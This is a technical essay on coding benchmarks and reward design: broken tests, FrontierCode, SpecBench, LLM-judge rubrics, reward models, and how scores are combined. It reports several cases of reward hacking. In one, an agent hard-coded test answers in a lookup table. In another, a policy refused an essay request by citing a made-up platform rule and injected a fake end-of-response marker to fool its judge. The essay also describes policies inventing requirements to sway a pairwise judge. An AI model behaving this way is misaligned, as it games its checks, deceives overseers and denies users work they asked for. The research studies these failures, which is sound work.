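The maintainers also reviewed the 31 changes that had failed the tests. These changes covered 27 issues, and the maintainers would have merged work on only one of them. That suggests false failures are rare, but OpenAI's audits found far more of them.

The difference begins with how these benchmarks get their tests. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes the usual method, which is to take a real change from a project's history and find tests that fail before the change and pass after it. A model's solution must pass those tests without breaking the tests that already passed. This is easy to automate, but the original programmer wrote the tests to check one solution. If that solution added a function called `calculate_fee`, the tests will call `calculate_fee`, and a model that names its function `delivery_fee` will fail unless the task mentioned the expected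 name.

In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article on the news site The Decoder, reports that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower, because models are more likely to fail problems whose tests reject correct solutions.

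METR's one issue in 27 is hard to compare with this figure. METR counted a false failure only if a maintainer would have merged the change, and these maintainers turned down nearly a third of human work. A working solution with poor style would therefore count as a false failure for OpenAI but not for METR. The sample is also so small that the true rate could be almost 20%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. Investigator agents then examined each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five experienced engineers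 reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken.

OpenAI groups the faults into four types:

- Overly strict tests require details of the implementation that the task never mentioned.
- Underspecified instructions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
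- Misleading instructions describe the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Most of these faults cause false failures, but low-coverage tests cause false passes. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose it for 4.1%. The agents may be worse at spotting what a test leaves out. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the real share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%.

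Models can pass some of the tasks that OpenAI considers broken. If they couldn't pass any, no model could score much above 70%, yet frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Passes on broken tasks must therefore make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Low-coverage tests would account for some of these passes. In other cases, a model might have guessed an unstated detail or seen the original solution during training.

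OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation. Gorinova and colleagues, who work at Tessl, a company that builds tools for coding agents, argue that the underlying problem is grading against a single reference solution. They propose tests that several solutions could pass, or at least a statement of which behaviours are required and which are incidental. For the delivery fee, such a test might check that a member always pays 2 less than a non-member for the same parcel, however the program calculates the fees. This would help with false failures, but Gorinova and colleagues also point out that a change can pass every test while making the code worse in ways a reviewer would immediately reject.

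### A benchmark for mergeable code

FrontierCode tries to measure what reviewers look for. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, built its 150 tasks with open-source maintainers, who spent more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers turned their own standards into a list of criteria, and the benchmark checks them in several ways:

| Question about the change | How FrontierCode checks it |
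|---|---|
| Does it work? | Hidden tests; on open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts names and similar details in the tests or the program |
| Does it break anything or violate the project's automatic checks? | Commands that build the project and check its style |
| Do the agent's own tests check the problem? | They must fail on the original code |
| Does it alter only what it needs to? | Limits on files and changed lines, sometimes with a language model's judgement |
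| Is it readable and in keeping with the project? | A language model reads the change against written instructions |

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

Running the agent's tests on the original code takes little compute and catches some useless tests. If the task is to fix a wrong fee, suite A passes both before and after the fix, so this check rejects it. But the check is weaker when the task is to add a new function. Any test that calls the function will fail on the original code because the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test only asserts that the result isn't None.

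One task shows how much stricter this is than ordinary testing. The agent must add a warning-printing function to a C++ project and use it for all warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The result on the screen is identical, but the change fails a blocker because if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there.

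Each task's author checked for false passes by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, and for false failures by writing a valid solution that differed from the reference. Authors also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separated them.

When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These sets overlap, so the figures imply a score of roughly 87% on the easiest 50, which means most of the difficulty is in a minority of the tasks.

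Cognition, which made the benchmark, sells a coding agent. It keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes it hard for outsiders to check its claim of far fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro. Its announcement gives the reduction as 81%, but applies that figure to false passes in one place and to both kinds of error in another. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check. According to Epoch AI, version 1.1 gives zero to runs that looked up the solution on the internet.

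By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on the 100 tasks that FrontierCode 1.1 reports as its main result. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced stricter standards and larger tasks, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and the same model's score fell to 45.5%. Other models fell much further, and the range across six leading models went from 47.0–54.6% on version 1.1 to 23.9–45.5% on version 2.0. Version 2.0 changed the projects, the task sizes and the grading at once, so the drop can't be attributed to stricter judgements of quality.

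A maintainer's criteria are also one person's view of one project. Writing them down in advance makes grading more consistent, but another maintainer might have treated the multi-line warning as minor. After all, METR's reviewers rejected 32% of the human changes that their own projects had merged.

### Do broader tests close the gap?

A designer who doesn't have 40 hours for each task might add more tests instead. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined what this achieves when agents build whole systems from scratch. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000).

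Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can see the *visible* tests and run them as often as it likes. In the standard version, each visible test checks one feature. The *held-out* tests, which the agent never sees, combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test might use one query to do all three. The specification already requires these combinations, and a reference solution passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure

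gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, so the gap mostly depended on how it did on the held-out tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models and tended to be larger for longer programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

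Most of the large gaps between visible and held-out test scores had an ordinary cause. In one database, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share the information needed for queries that combined features. The database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Deliberate exploits were rare but could produce very large gaps. On the C compiler task, one agent used an existing compiler to calculate the right outputs for the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its submission looked up each program in the table, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure compared only visible scores, so it kept the lookup table.

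It is safer to read the gap as a measure of false passes, though Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking. An agent that tried to connect the database features and failed would have the same gap as one that never tried. The agents' weights also stayed fixed while they repeatedly revised a program, so the experiment shows what optimising against visible tests does to one program, not what training on those tests would do to a policy.

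Zhao and colleagues compared three levels of coverage by the visible tests to see whether broader tests would help. Coverage here means how many of the required behaviours the tests check, not how many lines they run. The lowest level had only single-feature tests. The next added tests that combined features, and the highest added combinations about as difficult as those in the held-out tests. The held-out tests were the same at all three levels.

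Adding tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 for the database, but broader tests increased it by 25 points for the C compiler. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more tests help when the agent could do the work but had no feedback that the work was needed. When the combinations are too hard for the agent, more tests can impose conflicting demands on tightly connected code.

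A smaller gap doesn't always mean a better program. The database passed every single-feature test and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points. If we add an equal number of visible combination tests and the unchanged program passes 35% of those too, its visible pass rate falls to 67.5% and its gap to 32.5 points. The held-out pass rate alone would compare the three levels better. This effect can't explain the compiler's result, since it makes the gap smaller.

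### Better tests in training

He et al. tested whether better tests produce a better policy. They took about 5,000 competition problems for which they had both TACO's tests and their own, and trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, twice with GRPO, changing only the tests between runs.

Their tests differ from TACO's mainly in where the inputs come from. A language model writes ten small inputs directly. It also writes programs that generate large random inputs, or inputs for each possible kind of answer, so that a yes-or-no problem doesn't end up with only "yes" cases. Finally, the model proposes some flawed solutions and writes programs to generate inputs that would make them fail. In one problem, for example, the task is to compute the total distance from every point in a tree to its root. A slow solution finishes in time on most random trees, which are shallow, but not on a long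 chain.

Up to eight human-written solutions then supply the expected outputs, and the method requires two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. For about a quarter of the problems, the language model also writes a program to compare answers, because more than one output can be right and an exact comparison would fail correct solutions. Measuring coverage would be awkward here, as He and colleagues point out, because training runs each problem's tests on hundreds of different programs and there is no single program to cover.

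They evaluated the results on 105 other problems:

| Model | Solved with one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with the new tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The model became slightly worse at solving problems on the first attempt when trained with TACO's tests, and slightly better when trained with the new ones. Each change amounts to only one or two problems out of 105, so neither is strong evidence. The improvement within ten attempts is more convincing, because the model trained with the new tests solved nine more problems than the original model and eight more than the one trained with TACO's tests. But He and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, for up to 100 steps. The new tests also have higher precision and recall on average, so the experiment can't show whether avoiding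 false passes or false failures mattered more.

Real software projects rarely have eight independent solutions to compare, so repairing the tests is harder. The alternative is to discard tasks with unreliable tests. *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge that does this for training tasks taken from GitHub. The Qwen Team had already checked that each task's tests failed on the original code and passed on the real solution, but that doesn't ensure that the tests match the instructions. In some tasks, the instructions referred to a private Slack discussion. In others, the tests checked something unrelated or required the program to reproduce a typo.

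The judge is a language model that can explore a task's code, run commands and read the tests. It answers two questions: are the instructions clear enough to work from, and do the tests check what the instructions ask for? Several runs vote on each answer. The Qwen Team compared the judge's answers with human labels:

| Version of the judge (three votes) | Clear instructions: precision / recall | Tests match instructions: precision / recall |
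|---|---|---|
| Basic | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| With worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| With examples and the real solution | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

Clarity is easier to judge than whether the tests match the instructions, because matching also requires the judge to work out what the tests cover, and the mismatches are often subtle. Showing the judge the real solution raised recall on matching by more than eight points but lowered precision by nearly three. The judge improves a set of tasks, but if "matching" is the positive label, precision of 75.9% means that about a quarter of the tasks it approves still have tests that don't match their instructions.

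The team used the filtered tasks for reinforcement learning on an internal model. *The Verification Horizon* reports better results with the filter than without it on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and similar results on SWE-bench Verified. It shows training curves but does not state the size of the gains. The gains on SWE-bench Pro are also harder to interpret because OpenAI estimates that 30% of that benchmark is broken.

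Bad tasks were much more common among those the model never solved. A designer who selects these tasks as the most challenging will therefore collect many that are impossible or unfair. Such a task only wastes computing time if every attempt fails, but an unfair task does more harm when a few attempts pass, because training then reinforces whatever they did to pass the tests.

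## Turning quality judgements into a reward

Maintainers notice faults that tests miss, but they can't read every attempt in a training run. Huang and colleagues scored 61,440 test suites in their run, and at ten minutes each, one person would need more than 10,000 hours to review them. Designers who want to reward quality therefore automate the judgement. They can ask a language model for one overall score, have it check the attempt against a rubric of separate questions, or train a reward model on examples of better and worse code.

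### Three criteria for a reward

*The Verification Horizon* proposes three criteria for comparing reward signals. *Scalability* is whether designers can produce the signal cheaply enough for training. *Faithfulness* is how much of what the user really wants it reflects. *Robustness* is whether it stays faithful on unusual inputs, and while a policy is learning to exploit it. The Qwen Team claims that most existing signals meet only two of the three:

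| Signal | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | No, they check only a thin layer of what the user wants | Relatively |
| LLM judges | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger policy can exploit them |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are generous. The agent that stored a compiler's answers in a lookup table passed 97% of its visible tests, so tests are only partly robust. METR's maintainers sometimes rejected changes that their own projects had merged, so experts are not fully consistent. The most doubtful entry is the faithfulness of LLM judges, which varies a lot with the judge and the kind of judgement.

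### One overall score

The prompt for an LLM judge contains the task, the attempt and scoring instructions. For the fee tests, the judge would receive the delivery company's written rules and a test suite, and reply with a number from 0 to 9. Whole numbers produce many ties, and tied attempts give GRPO nothing to learn from. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. If a judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the reward is 7.4.

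The judge has to read every attempt, and a *reasoning judge*, which writes out its analysis before scoring, takes much longer over each one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning judges needed as much hardware as the training itself, four servers with eight GPUs each, for runs of up to 120 hours. Comparing attempts in pairs takes even more computation, because eight attempts make 28 pairs. Training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware.

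A single score is also hard to check. If suite D gets a 7, nobody can tell whether the judge deducted points for a missing combination of weight and membership or for an unhelpful test name. The judge also sets its own penalty for each fault, which may change from one attempt to the next.

### A rubric for the fee tests

A rubric splits the judgement into questions that someone has written in advance. The judge receives the task, the attempt and the rubric, and answers each question. In the simplest form, the answers are yes or no, each question has a weight, and

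score = total weight of the questions answered "yes" ÷ total weight of all the questions

Here is an illustrative rubric for the fee tests, with the answers a careful judge would give:

| Question | Weight | Suite A | Suite D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every test check an exact fee? | 3 | No | Yes |
| Does a test check a parcel of exactly 10? | 3 | No | Yes |
| Are all the expected fees consistent with the written rules? | 3 | Yes | Yes |
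| Do the tests cover heavy and light parcels for both members and non-members? | 2 | No | No |
| Does every test add something new? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **4/12 = 0.33** | **10/12 = 0.83** |

Branch coverage gave these two suites the same score. The rubric separates them, and a designer can see exactly where each one lost points.

The score depends heavily on the question's wording, though. Suite A gets three points for consistent fees only because it contains no expected fees, so none can be wrong. If the question also required at least one expected fee, A's score would fall to 0.08.

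If the company's rules say "10 or more", suite D's boundary test expects the wrong fee, and D's score falls to 7/12, or 0.58. The judge can catch this mistake because it has the written rules, but that is still a good score for a suite that enforces a bug. The designer could make consistency a blocker, as in FrontierCode. Then D would get 0 and A would keep its 0.33, so training would favour A, the vague suite, unless checking an exact fee were a blocker too.

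### Scoring patches without running tests

Writing good rubrics by hand for each task is slow. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had a model write them. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project's code, then wrote a list of yes-or-no items, weighted from 1 to 3. The items covered whether a patch (a proposed set of changes to the code) edited only what it needed to, met the requirements, avoided cheating such as weakening the tests, and would run properly. GPT-5 then graded each patch against the list without running any code.

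They tried the method on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. A weaker model wrote 16 patches for each problem, and each method chose one. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests:

| How the patch was chosen | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
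| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own solution | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| One overall score from an LLM judge | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written by an agent | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Using the hidden tests (the upper limit) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric beat the overall score by 3.5 and 4.0 points on the two sets of patches, or about 18 and 20 problems. However, the model that wrote the rubric had explored the project, and the judge giving an overall score hadn't. When the same model wrote its rubrics from the problem description alone, the results fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points, leaving the rubric slightly behind the overall score on the first set and 2.6 points ahead on the second. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing the code, and less from splitting the judgement into items.

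A rubric cost an average of $0.245 to write, and grading a patch cost $0.003. All attempts at a task can share one rubric, so the cost per attempt falls as the number of attempts grows. The grading was also fairly repeatable. When GPT-5 graded 100 of Sonnet's items five times each, its answer changed on 2% of them, compared with 9% of the items written by Qwen3-32B, which were presumably less clear.

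Repeatable grading can still be wrong. The original human fixes all pass the benchmark's tests, but they averaged only 0.82 on Sonnet's rubrics. They often lost points because the rubric was too specific about which part of the code to change. Tests that accept only one solution have the same problem.

In other cases, grading with a rubric reveals a fault that the tests miss. One patch for Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, passed every test but got a low rubric score. The library crashed because one function passed an empty value to another that needed a real one. The patch returned a dummy box of zero size whenever the value was empty, which prevents the crash but leaves its cause in place. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the rubric-based objections to test-passing patches on a sample of 100 problems. It classed 54% as useful and 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or mistaken.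 GPT-5 had also done the grading, so this isn't an independent check.

The rubrics did less well with stronger models' patches. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, retested the method with eight attempts per problem:

| Patches by | Chosen at random | Chosen by rubric | Best of the eight | Problems with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 58.6% | 62.8% | 76.2% | 57.2% |
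| Qwen 3.6 27B | 64.5% | 65.6% | 78.6% | 88.8% |

For Qwen 3.6 27B, the rubric was barely better than chance, and it left the leading patches tied on nearly nine problems in ten. A list of yes-or-no questions stops distinguishing a policy's attempts once the policy meets most of the items. Yao and colleagues had fewer ties when a model wrote the rubric after seeing the attempts, then added questions for any that were still tied.

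Raghavendra and colleagues used their rubrics only to choose among finished patches. They leave training with the rubrics to future work and name reward hacking as one of the difficulties.

### Does a checklist beat an overall score?

The Qwen Team compared an overall score with a checklist score, which is the share of checklist items that a program meets. An agent gave both scores after examining the whole program and writing and running its own tests. The experiment used 104 tasks, with up to four programs for each. The team concluded that the overall score agreed with the benchmark's tests much better than the checklist score did.

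The published results are more mixed. With the first three versions of the judge's instructions, the checklist correlated better with the tests than the overall score did, by as much as 0.62 to 0.53. With the fourth version, the overall score had a small lead, which it kept across four judge models. One possible reason is that the checklist counted every item equally, so a missing main feature lowered the score no more than a missing detail.

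The judge's instructions mattered at least as much as the form of the score. Early versions of the judge often tested functions individually without checking that the whole program ran. They sometimes repaired the program before grading it, or dismissed a failed test by arguing that the program's behaviour was acceptable. Telling the judge to avoid these habits, and not to read more code than necessary, raised the share of tasks on which it picked the best program from 57.9% to 67.4%. A longer list of rules then lowered the share to 59.6%. That drop is only about eight tasks and may be partly chance, but it gives designers a reason to test a longer rubric before assuming it is better.

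### Learning from preferences

A *reward model* learns its standards from examples. Each training example contains a task and two pieces of code, with a label for the better one. The model gives each piece a score, and training adjusts the scores so that the better piece usually gets the higher one. The usual formula is

probability that A is better than B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

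If A scores 1.5 more than B, the model predicts an 82% chance that A is better. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores one attempt at a time, and that score is the reward.

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained reward models of this kind for code, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. The models cover five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. A user can choose any combination, so the same model can score a program for security alone or for both security and speed.

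Most of the work comes before training the policy. Paul and colleagues collected more than 350,000 pairs of programs, along with 110,000 general preferences. Many of the code pairs come from changes that GitHub projects had accepted, with the version after the change counted as better. Once trained, the scoring model uses fairly little compute because it produces a number without writing out any reasoning.

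Paul and colleagues argue that rewards based on running code exclude most real software, which depends on other packages and is hard to run in isolation. Running time is also a noisy measure unless the designer tightly controls the environment. When they tried dozens of existing reward models on about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages, the models judged other criteria much less well than correctness. Their own results suggest that larger models do better and that what a model learns in one language carries over well to others.

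Accepted changes are an imperfect record of quality. A project may accept a change that makes a program faster but harder to read, so labelling it as good is correct for speed but wrong for readability. If accepted changes also tend to add code, the model could learn to prefer longer programs, and reading the rubric would not reveal that preference.

*The Verification Horizon* argues more generally against reward models because they compress varied and changing wishes into a fixed approximation that a stronger policy will learn to exploit. For ordinary programming conversations, the Qwen Team instead trained directly on users' reactions. A judge labelled users' replies to a coding assistant and, excluding opening requests, rated 20.0% negative, 3.5% positive and 76.6% neutral. Training then made the model more likely to produce responses users had approved of and less likely to produce those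 they had rejected. The model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the same conversations. The team didn't compare this with a reward model trained on the same reactions, so its argument against reward models remains plausible but untested.

### Ranking models and ranking attempts

A judge can rank models well and still be a poor reward. The Qwen Team's web-page experiment gives some evidence of this. Eight models each attempted 671 web-development tasks, and each task had a checklist with an average of 25.9 items. About 38% of the items concerned whether the page worked, 19% its content, 13% its appearance, 13% its layout, 9% ease of use and 7% technical matters. The judge received the code and screenshots, and scored each item from 0 to 10 instead of answering yes or no. The Qwen Team then compared the results with people's judgements:

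| Judge | Prompt | Rank correlation for the eight models | Pairs of models in the same order | Agreement on individual comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Default | 0.81 | 24 of 28 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Strict | 0.81 | 24 of 28 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Default | 0.91 | 25 of 28 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Strict | 0.91 | 25 of 28 | 36.1% |

(The fourth column follows from the published Kendall's τ, which is 0.71 for one judge and 0.79 for the other.)

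The last column is hard to interpret. *The Verification Horizon* calls it "battle agreement" and reports 15,698 comparisons in total, but doesn't define agreement or explain how it treats ties. The figures can't mean that the judge picked the worse page most of the time. If every comparison had a winner, guessing would be right half the time, and a judge that was wrong on 60% of them would tend to rank the models backwards.

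A tie is probably a third possible result. If people called 40% of the comparisons ties and the judge almost never did, agreement of 41% would mean that the judge picked the right winner in 68% of the remaining comparisons, and 34% would mean 57%. Eight models make 28 pairs, so 671 tasks should give 18,788 comparisons, but about a sixth of them are missing. One judge's number of agreements, 5,368, is also exactly the number of pages in the experiment, which could be a coincidence or an error in the table. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often the judge is wrong, though they suggest that it is much less reliable for single pages than for whole models.

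This is possible because averaging removes random errors. Suppose people prefer one model's page to another's on 60% of tasks, and the judge agrees with them 70% of the time, with its errors falling at random. The judge then prefers the better model's page on

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of tasks

With about 560 comparisons for each pair of models, a 54% preference puts the two models in the right order about 97% of the time. But the judge is still wrong about 30% of the individual pages.

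Training uses those individual judgements, because GRPO compares attempts at one task without first averaging over hundreds of others. The attempts are also likely to be more alike than pages by different models, so they are harder to rank. Yao and colleagues show that subtracting the group's mean removes the error if a judge overrates every attempt at a task by the same amount, but if it overrates only some of them, the error stays in their advantages.

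A policy can learn from a fairly inaccurate judge, because random errors partly cancel over thousands of groups. Yao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on rubric scores for unfinished attempts, stopping each one after a fixed number of steps. The scores ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as the final tests only 60–65% of the time. Yet the trained model solved 51.6% of the evaluation tasks, compared with 49.7% for a model trained on complete attempts, and the training used 52.7% fewer tokens. A stronger model had written the rubrics by comparing earlier attempts with known test results. Training on rubrics that a weaker model wrote without those results didn't match training on tests.

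The researchers also discarded groups in which the rubric scores hardly differed, because normalising the scores within a group can magnify the judge's noise.

### Longer code and a judge that uses the page

Systematic errors don't cancel out, and a policy can learn to produce whatever causes them. When the Qwen Team used static judges as the reward for building web pages, the policy raised its scores by writing more and more CSS and JavaScript, the code that controls how a page looks and behaves. The paper shows this growth in its training curves but gives no figures for how much longer the code became.

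A static judge has only the code and some screenshots, so it has to guess whether a menu opens or a form rejects a bad entry. Longer code probably looks like more evidence that each feature exists. Asking the judge to be stricter might not help much. In the web-page experiment, the strict prompt lowered and spread out the scores but didn't change the models' ranking.

The Qwen Team therefore built a judge that uses the page. For an online version of the delivery-fee calculator, it would work like this:

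1. A model reads the task and information about the page, then plans all the actions at once, such as entering a weight of 12, ticking the membership box and pressing "Calculate".
2. A program carries out the plan in a real browser and records what happens.
3. A judge compares frames from the recording, along with the source code, with the rubric. If the page shows a fee of 8 instead of 6, the discount doesn't work, however convincing the code looks.

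Planning every action in advance is less flexible than letting an agent decide each step after seeing the result of the last one. The Qwen Team chose to plan in advance because a full agent would cost more and could compound its own mistakes.

With this judge as the reward, code length stayed stable and the policy scored higher on tests than with either of two static judges. This is good evidence that observing behaviour removes much of the benefit of extra code. Some of the benefit may remain, because the judge still receives the source code and the plan may not exercise every feature.

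The team also used the interactive judge to choose the best of four attempts as training examples for an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus. The model's score on a benchmark with human evaluators rose from 78 to 84. The team did not compare these examples with ones chosen by a static judge, so the result shows that the filter was useful but not how much the interaction contributed.

The interactive judge is still noisy. The Qwen Team had it score the same recordings five times and converted the results to Elo ratings. The standard deviation was 8.5 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.4 for a version of Qwen3.7-Max, and the two models were about 40 points apart. The ratings are steady enough to rank the two models, but each combines 300 tasks, so scores for a single page probably vary much more.

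### When a stronger judge makes hacking harder to see

Liu and colleagues tested whether using a better judge prevents reward hacking on general requests, such as writing essays, with a design similar to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and had the large model score the results.

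| Small judge | Agreement with the large judge | Large judge's scores during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Similar pattern |
| 8 billion, reasoning, but no examples of the large judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Similar pattern |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained on the large judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

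(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.)

Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason ended up hacking its reward. Most got the maximum score of 9 from the small judge while their ratings from the large judge kept falling. This happened with judges from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although with larger judges it took longer and the policies reached a higher peak first. Penalizing drift from the original model didn't prevent the hacking.

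The rubrics, which the large judge wrote, improved the small judge's agreement with it, especially before the small judge had any special training, when agreement rose from 41.7 to 60.9. But they didn't stop the hacking. The second and fourth judges in the table have almost the same agreement with the large judge, yet training on them produced opposite results. So accuracy on a fixed set of examples, which Paul and colleagues also used to measure their reward models, can't establish that a judge is safe to train on.

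Reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem, particularly when they reasoned at length. A judge that wrote an average of 43 tokens before scoring led to worse hacking than one that wrote 200, and one that wrote almost 1,000 gave the best results. In training with that judge, the large judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply.

When the researchers read the policies' responses, they found that the high scores came from deception. One user had asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits that lead to success. A policy trained from Llama 3.1 8B refused, claiming that the platform's rules prohibited writing essays. It then printed a false end-of-response marker, praised its own refusal as correct, and made up a rule that banned what the user had asked for. The researchers read 100 of this policy's responses and found the same strategy in all of them.

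This combines refusal with *prompt injection*, which is text that a model mistakes for part of its instructions. The judge's prompt already contained warnings about it, because earlier policies had produced similar attacks. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target this pattern, but the large judge still didn't detect it.

The same policy also scored 89.6% on creative writing in Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each response with another model's. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. A policy trained with a pairwise judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests. Its responses added requirements that they already met, and GPT-4.1 treated those as the user's own and marked the other response down for missing them. Both judges are old by late 2026, and newer ones may be harder to exploit, but the policy that exploited them was much smaller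 than the large judge.

The trick most likely transferred because the small judge had learned to reason like the large one and so shared its weaknesses. Judges without reasoning had different weaknesses, and policies that exploited those got lower scores from the large judge. A small judge that imitates the large one more closely can therefore make hacking harder to notice, because the large judge, which the designer uses as a check, also gives high scores to the responses that exploit the small one.

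Liu and colleagues didn't study programming, so their results can't show how quickly a coding policy would find a similar trick. One obvious trick would be to add a comment to suite A claiming that a maintainer had checked every boundary against the company's rules. The comment would leave the suite's coverage and mutation score unchanged, but a judge reading the file might believe it. Removing comments before judging would block this version, but it would also hide documentation that the judge should assess. The policy could also still put the claim in the name of a test.

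## Combining measurements and judgements in one reward

Measurements and judgements fail in different ways, so designers often want both. But GRPO needs a single number for each attempt, and the rule for combining the scores can matter as much as the scores themselves.

### Five rules and two suites

Suite A from the delivery-fee example runs every branch, so its branch coverage is 1.0, but it checks only that the fee isn't None. Suite B checks one exact fee and has branch coverage of 0.5. Suppose a judge gives A 0.2 and B 0.6, which reverses their order by coverage.

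A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. If coverage has weight *w* and the quality judgement has weight 1 − *w*, A gets *w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) and B gets 0.5*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*). A scores higher when *w* is greater than 4/9. With equal weights, A, which checks almost nothing, gets 0.60 and B gets 0.55.

A *product* gives A 0.2 and B 0.3. One low score makes the whole reward low, and a zero makes it zero. But a product can rank suites in the wrong order if a score can be negative. CVeDRL's basic reward for a failed assertion is −1.5. Multiplying that by a judge's score of 0.8 gives −1.2, and multiplying it by 0.2 gives −0.3, so the suite the judge rated higher gets the lower reward.

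A *gate* counts the judgement only if the attempt meets a measured condition. If a suite must kill at least half of the four fee mutants, suite A kills none and gets nothing, while suite B kills three and gets its judgement score of 0.6. A poorly chosen condition can reward the worse suite. For example, a gate that required full branch coverage would give A 0.2 and B nothing.

A *constraint* maximises one score while keeping another above a minimum, usually on average across the policy's attempts. A designer might want the best judge score with average coverage of at least 0.8. A standard method puts a price, λ, on coverage:

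reward = judge score + λ(coverage − 0.8)

The multiplier λ rises while average coverage is below 0.8 and falls towards zero while it is above. Suite A scores higher than suite B once λ passes 0.8, which is equivalent to a coverage weight of 4/9, so this method is a weighted sum whose weights adjust automatically. It constrains only the average, so individual suites can still fall below the minimum. For example, a policy that writes suites like A 60% of the time and suites like B 40% of the time has an average coverage of exactly 0.8.

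A *Pareto comparison* ranks one attempt above another only if the first *dominates* the second, meaning it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A has more coverage and B has the higher judge score, so neither dominates. A suite with full coverage and a judge score of 0.9 would dominate both.

| Rule | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
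| Weighted sum, 0.3 on coverage | 0.44 | 0.57 | B |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.30 | B |
| Gate at half the mutants killed | 0 | 0.60 | B |
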